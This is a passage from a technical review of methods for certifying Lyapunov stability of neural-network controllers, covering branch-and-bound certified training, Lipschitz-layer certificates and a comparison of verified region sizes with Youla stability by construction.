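Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on boxes instead. For each box, they use linear bound propagation to compute an upper limit on the violation, and adjust both networks to lower it. After each pass through the data, they split each failing box in two along the direction that reduces the training loss most. A separate loss term favors a large region of attraction, because training could otherwise satisfy the condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing. After training, α,β-CROWN starts from the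 resulting boxes and splits them further where necessary.

The hardest plants were quadrotors that move in a vertical plane. With all six states measured, verification took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for the 2024 method, and the verified region had about 16 times the volume. In the other version, the controller receives only some measurements and relies on an observer, so the certificate must also cover estimation errors, for a total of eight variables. Verification took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, and the verified region had 164 times the volume. Without the boxes from training, α,β-CROWN had not finished after 12 hours.

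For the eight-variable problem, training took two hours and ended with 20 million boxes, 94 per cent of which already passed. Verification still had to examine 2.7 billion more. Shi and colleagues assume the dynamics are known exactly and acknowledge that the method has been limited to low-dimensional plants. If verification fails, they continue training, which may not help when the dimension is too high.

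### Lyapunov functions from Lipschitz networks

In a July 2026 paper, Wei and colleagues bring built-in bounds back into the search by building both the controller and V mainly from sandwich layers. They also allow for disturbances of limited size. Their *robust control Lyapunov function* has to decrease under every permitted disturbance whenever the state is farther than μ from the equilibrium. The state then ends up in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but the disturbances may keep it from settling at the equilibrium itself.

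If the activation is smooth, a known Lipschitz bound for each layer also yields bounds on the second and third derivatives of V, which allow much larger boxes. With a Lipschitz bound alone, the uncertainty about a function grows in proportion to the size of the box. With the slope at the centre and a bound on the second derivative, it grows with the square of the size, so it falls much faster as boxes shrink. For the four-dimensional unit cube, with both bounds equal to 10 and an accuracy of 0.05, the worst-case formulas of Wei and colleagues give, up to a constant factor, about 26 billion boxes with the Lipschitz bound alone and 640,000 with the second derivative. The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the dimension.

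In experiments on a cart-pole with four states, checking that V decreases took 13 seconds with the higher derivatives and had not finished after 4 hours without them. With the higher derivatives, the same check took 8.4 minutes for a six-state quadrotor and 9.5 hours for an eight-state robot arm. Halving the Lipschitz bound of V reduced these two times to 4.9 minutes and 5.1 hours, although part of that speedup may come from the loss of precision mentioned earlier.

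Layer type affected the size of the verified region as well as the speed. On the pendulum, the region filled 74 per cent of the box with sandwich layers, 61 per cent with orthogonal layers and 60 per cent with spectral normalization. On the cart-pole, it filled about 5 per cent of the box with each of the three.

The controllers are still fairly sensitive. Wei and colleagues set each policy's bound at or slightly above the gain of an LQR controller, giving bounds of 38 for the pendulum and 84 for the cart-pole. They also start training from the LQR solution, because random starting weights often fail for larger plants. The certificates cover only small disturbances. For the quadrotor, these are sideways accelerations of up to 0.003 m/s², about 0.03 per cent of gravity.

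Another weakness is that the algorithm may report success once it has located the worst value of the condition to within 10⁻⁶, even if it has not ruled out a violation of that size. For the quadrotor and the arm, the required rate of decrease is only 10⁻⁶ times the distance from the equilibrium, so a run that stops at the tolerance would not strictly prove that V decreases at distances below 1. Finding a non-negative lower limit for every box does prove this, apart from rounding errors.

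### How large the verified regions are

The table compares the larger problems. Shares are fractions of the volume of the box searched, and times exclude training unless stated. The boxes and computers differ between rows, so the results can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Plant | Variables | Property | Verified region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 | Contraction, if runs stay inside | Whole box | 12 min, with training |
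| Shi and colleagues | Cart-pole | 4 | Convergence to equilibrium | 8.4% | 2.7 s |
| Shi and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | Convergence to equilibrium | 1.0% | 49 s |
| Shi and colleagues | Planar quadrotor with observer | 8 | Convergence to equilibrium | 0.11% | 0.8 h |
| Wei and colleagues | Cart-pole | 4 | Convergence to a neighbourhood | 5.4% | 14 s |
| Wei and colleagues | Robot arm | 8 | Convergence to a neighbourhood | Share not reported | 9.5 h |

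The percentages are small partly because of geometry. A ball that touches every face of a cube fills 31 per cent of it in four dimensions, 8 per cent in six and only 1.6 per cent in eight. Wei and colleagues also tested a ring of connected subsystems, and the share they verified fell from 30 per cent with four states to 6 per cent with six and 0.85 per cent with eight, not much faster than the share filled by the ball. Large ratios of volume need the same caution, because if the region keeps its shape, 164 times the volume in eight dimensions means that it is about 1.9 times as wide in each direction.

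### Compared with stability by construction

Both approaches need a model. Wei and colleagues state that their method cannot certify an unknown plant, but if the model's error has a proven bound, the proof can include that error as a disturbance. The Youla construction also needs a base controller and usually an observer, whose properties the designer must establish for all states. Searching a region replaces this analysis with computation. But two of the four methods start from an LQR controller, so they still rely on a design that works near the equilibrium.

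One of Wei and colleagues' plants is the three-state system from Barbara and colleagues' experiment in which the cost function rewards doing nothing. In a box from −5 to 5 in each state, the learned certificate covers about 40 per cent of the volume, while the LQR controller's certificate covers 0.12 per cent. But the base controller from that experiment brings the undisturbed plant back from every state if the input is unlimited. If a designer can find such a controller by analysis, the Youla construction gives a much wider guarantee without a search.

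Sometimes only a regional guarantee is possible, as in the tanh example, where the limited input cannot bring the state back once it passes ±5. Region-by-region methods can account for such limits by including the clipped input in the verifier's calculation.

The approaches differ most when training continues. A Youla controller with an exact linear model remains stabilizing after every update, but a verified certificate applies to only one set of weights. Shi and colleagues note that further training can create violations in boxes that had already passed. Small changes may be harmless if the proof has a margin. For example, the policy's output can change by up to 0.05 before V could increase if h is at most −0.05 everywhere in the region, V has Lipschitz bound 1, a one-unit change in control moves the next state by at most one unit, and the next state also stays in the box. Larger updates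 require verifying the controller again, which would take hours each time for the robot arm.

A controller verified only within a region cannot simply serve as the base controller of a Youla design either, because a learned correction could push the plant's state outside that region.
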